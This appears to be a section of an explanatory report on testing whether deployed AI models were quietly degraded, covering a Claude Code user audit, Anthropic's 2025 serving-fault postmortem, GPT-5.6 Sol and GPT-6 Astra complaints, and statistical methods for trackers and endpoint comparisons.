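Two of the audit's more striking findings don't hold up. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to those phrases, so it was bound to match the later period better. The other finding, that Anthropic had begun rationing reasoning by load, is based on a change in how much the median signature length varied between hours of the day, from 2.6-fold before 8 March to 8.8-fold after. The 8.8-fold figure comes from a single hour with 13 blocks of reasoning. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the later variation is also 2.6-fold.

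The audit is good evidence that this user's sessions changed in mid-February, and Anthropic should have taken it seriously. Its author also claimed that Anthropic had limited only subscribers. Sending the same tasks through both the subscription and the API, which lets other software use the model directly, would have tested that claim.

### Serving faults in 2025

A fault in the servers can make a model worse even when the weights, prompt and effort stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three such faults that overlapped that August and September.

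The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, that rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers as earlier ones, so some people had a bad experience for hours while others noticed nothing.

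Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 points, which no ordinary test would detect. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points. A user whose requests all go to the wrong servers sees a 20-point drop, so users who report a large decline and users who report none can both be right.

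The second fault occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third arose because Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the software for one type of chip converted some steps to 32 bits. Parts of the system then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the system could drop the most probable token altogether. An earlier workaround had hidden a related fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. When Anthropic removed the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

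Rare token errors can look like a loss of depth. A fault that ruins one token in 10,000 would hit only 1% of 100-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token traces. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the damage would be smaller than these figures suggest. This ability also helped hide such faults from Anthropic's evaluations.

In that report, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial directly, but the faults described in the report are enough to explain degraded answers without deliberate throttling.

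### Complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to all users in July 2026. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026). OpenAI temporarily lifted its five-hour usage limit for subscribers and changed how it ran the model. Thibault Sottiaux, of the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex, expected this change to give subscribers about 10% more usage. Willison quotes him as announcing changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board". OpenAI acknowledged changing how it served Sol, but did not acknowledge making it reason less.

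Users measured two other changes. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the average request in Codex took 18 seconds on 12 July and 59 seconds a week later. Sol's context window had also shrunk without notice, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Vaughan attributes both changes to limited infrastructure. A smaller window could hurt long sessions, because Codex has to condense or discard earlier work sooner. The slower responses are weak evidence about reasoning depth, since a request can take longer because the servers are busy or because the model is reasoning more.

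*GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5* (Schmalbach) compares one user's records from two 14-day periods of about 1,700 sessions each, with both models at the "xhigh" effort setting. Sol used 16.45 million tokens per session and GPT-5.5 used 7.30 million, which suggests that Sol was not doing less work. But most of these tokens must be earlier text that the harness sent back to the model on each turn, so the totals don't show how much Sol reasoned. The tasks also differed.

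The complaints about GPT-6 Astra rest on much weaker evidence. A few days after the model's release in September 2026, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) relayed forum posts alleging that OpenAI was sending many Chinese-language users to cheaper models. The article suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits as possible reasons, but offers no measurements. Its headline says OpenAI had begun to fix the problem, but the only support for this is a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software, which some users thought had helped a little. The article doesn't quote OpenAI, so the routing claim is unconfirmed.

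### How an outsider can test a release

Testers should start before anything seems wrong, because a developer may withdraw the old version. They should save a private set of problems that require different depths of reasoning, along with the exact prompts and the marking program. They should also keep their own logs. In the discussion under Cherny's reply, the audit's author warned that Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days by default.

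When complaints begin, testers should run the saved problems several times in each of these ways:

- through the API, with a pinned version and a fixed effort setting
- through the product at its default settings
- through the product at the effort setting it used before
- through the product in a session that has been idle for over an hour and then resumed

Testers should record the product version as well as the model version, and alternate between the API and the product over the same days. Using several accounts is better than using one, because a fault may affect only certain users. The product adds instructions and tools, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the API's, and each should be compared with its own earlier results.

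In the Claude Code case, the lower default would have affected only the second of these runs and any resumed session that also used the default. The deletion bug would have affected only resumed sessions on tasks that take several turns. The word limit would have affected every product run. The API run should have stayed level throughout, since Anthropic found no fault there. If testers then added the word limit to the API prompt and accuracy fell, they would have confirmed the cause without Anthropic's help.

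If token use has changed too, accuracy-token curves show whether the model is worse at equal length or just writes less.

### What a daily tracker can detect

Some websites run a benchmark every day and report whether a product has declined. *The Claude Code Nerf* notes that Marginlab's tracker still showed a normal status for Claude Code around the time of Laurenzo's complaint, and takes this as a sign that benchmarks miss what users experience in long sessions. That is plausible, but a small tracker can also miss a real decline by chance.

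Suppose a tracker runs the same 50 problems each day, and random variation in the model's answers has a variance of 0.10 per problem. The standard error of a day's score is √(0.10/50), or 4.5 points. Even with a perfectly known baseline, one day's score has to fall by almost 9 points to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall, the tracker needs

n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² = 872 answers,

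which takes 18 days. Anthropic removed its word limit after four. If it had lowered the tracker's score by 3 points, the tracker would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it in that time.

Checking for a significant change every day creates the opposite problem, with about 18 false alarms a year at the 5% level. A cumulative sum chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, handles this better by adding up small shortfalls:

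S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + baseline − today's score − k).

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With k set to half the daily standard error and h to five times that error, false alarms occur about once in 930 days. A lasting fall of one standard error, here 4.5 points, takes about ten days on average to trigger an alarm. Smaller falls take longer to detect, and the only way to detect them sooner is to run more problems.

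A tracker should also run an open model on the tester's own computer. If that model's score falls on the same day as the released model's, the fault is probably in the grading program or the test setup. A tracker that starts a new session for each problem would never have found the deletion bug, however many problems it ran.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Users often suspect that an endpoint, the address to which software sends requests for a model, has quietly switched to a cheaper model. Asking the model for its name is unreliable because the system prompt can dictate the answer. 快科技 describes a web page that tries to identify GPT models from the random numbers they produce. The idea is sound, since models strongly favor certain numbers when asked for random ones, but the article gives no error rates for the page.

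A tester can do this more rigorously by sending both endpoints the same short prompt a few hundred times with identical settings. If a and b are the shares of each possible answer from the two endpoints, the distance between them is

D = ½ × (sum of |a − b| over all answers).

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the endpoints never give the same answer. A permutation test checks whether D is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates D. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a D at least as large as the real one.

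Suppose a tester sends each endpoint 300 separate requests for a number from 1 to 10, and one endpoint answers 7 in 62% of them and the other in 48%. That difference alone gives z = 3.5, which is strong evidence that the endpoints differ. Using several prompts makes the test more sensitive, as long as the tester averages D over all of them instead of picking the prompt with the largest gap.

A significant difference doesn't prove that the weights differ, because a change in system prompt, effort setting, temperature or rounding could have the same effect. The test therefore works best for comparing one API endpoint at two dates, or the same model served by two companies. A product and an API will almost always differ, because the product adds its own instructions. As with tests of depth, comparing an endpoint with itself checks for false alarms.

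Occasional misrouting is much harder to find. If only 16% of requests go to the other model, the 14-point gap in this example shrinks to 2.2 points, and the test needs about 39 times as many answers. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the model reasons less deeply, because only the saved problems can test reasoning depth.

### Likely causes of each pattern

The table applies only if the differences are too large to be due to chance and the marking program works equally well on old and new answers.

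| Pattern of results | Likeliest cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The product does worse at its default effort but not at the earlier setting; the API is unchanged | Lower default effort | Compare reasoning tokens at both settings |
| The product does worse at every effort setting, even in new sessions; the API is unchanged | New system prompt or other harness change | Add the new instructions to the API prompt, or go back to an older version of the product |
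| Only long or resumed sessions get worse | Lost reasoning or a smaller context window | Repeat the task in one unbroken session, then after an hour's pause |
| The API and the product both get worse, but only for some accounts or at some hours | Misrouting or another server fault | Repeat from several accounts and through another cloud provider |
| Answers contain stray characters or odd slips, mostly in long outputs | Fault in number precision or token selection | Compare error rates in short and long answers |
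| A pinned version gets worse for everyone at fixed settings, and its answers to short prompts change too | Changed weights or a lasting change in serving | Ask the developer, and test another provider of the same version |
| Only an unpinned name gets worse; the older pinned version is unchanged | New weights behind the name | Compare both versions' accuracy-token curves |
| Visible reasoning shrinks, but billed tokens and accuracy don't | Hidden or summarised reasoning | Look for a display setting |
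| Billed reasoning tokens fall, but accuracy holds at every depth | More concise reasoning | Add deeper problems |
| Responses slow down, but accuracy and token use don't change | Busy servers | Repeat at a quieter time |
| Every saved test is unchanged, but users' own work goes worse | Harder tasks, higher expectations or a fault the tests don't cover | Rerun old tasks from the users' logs |
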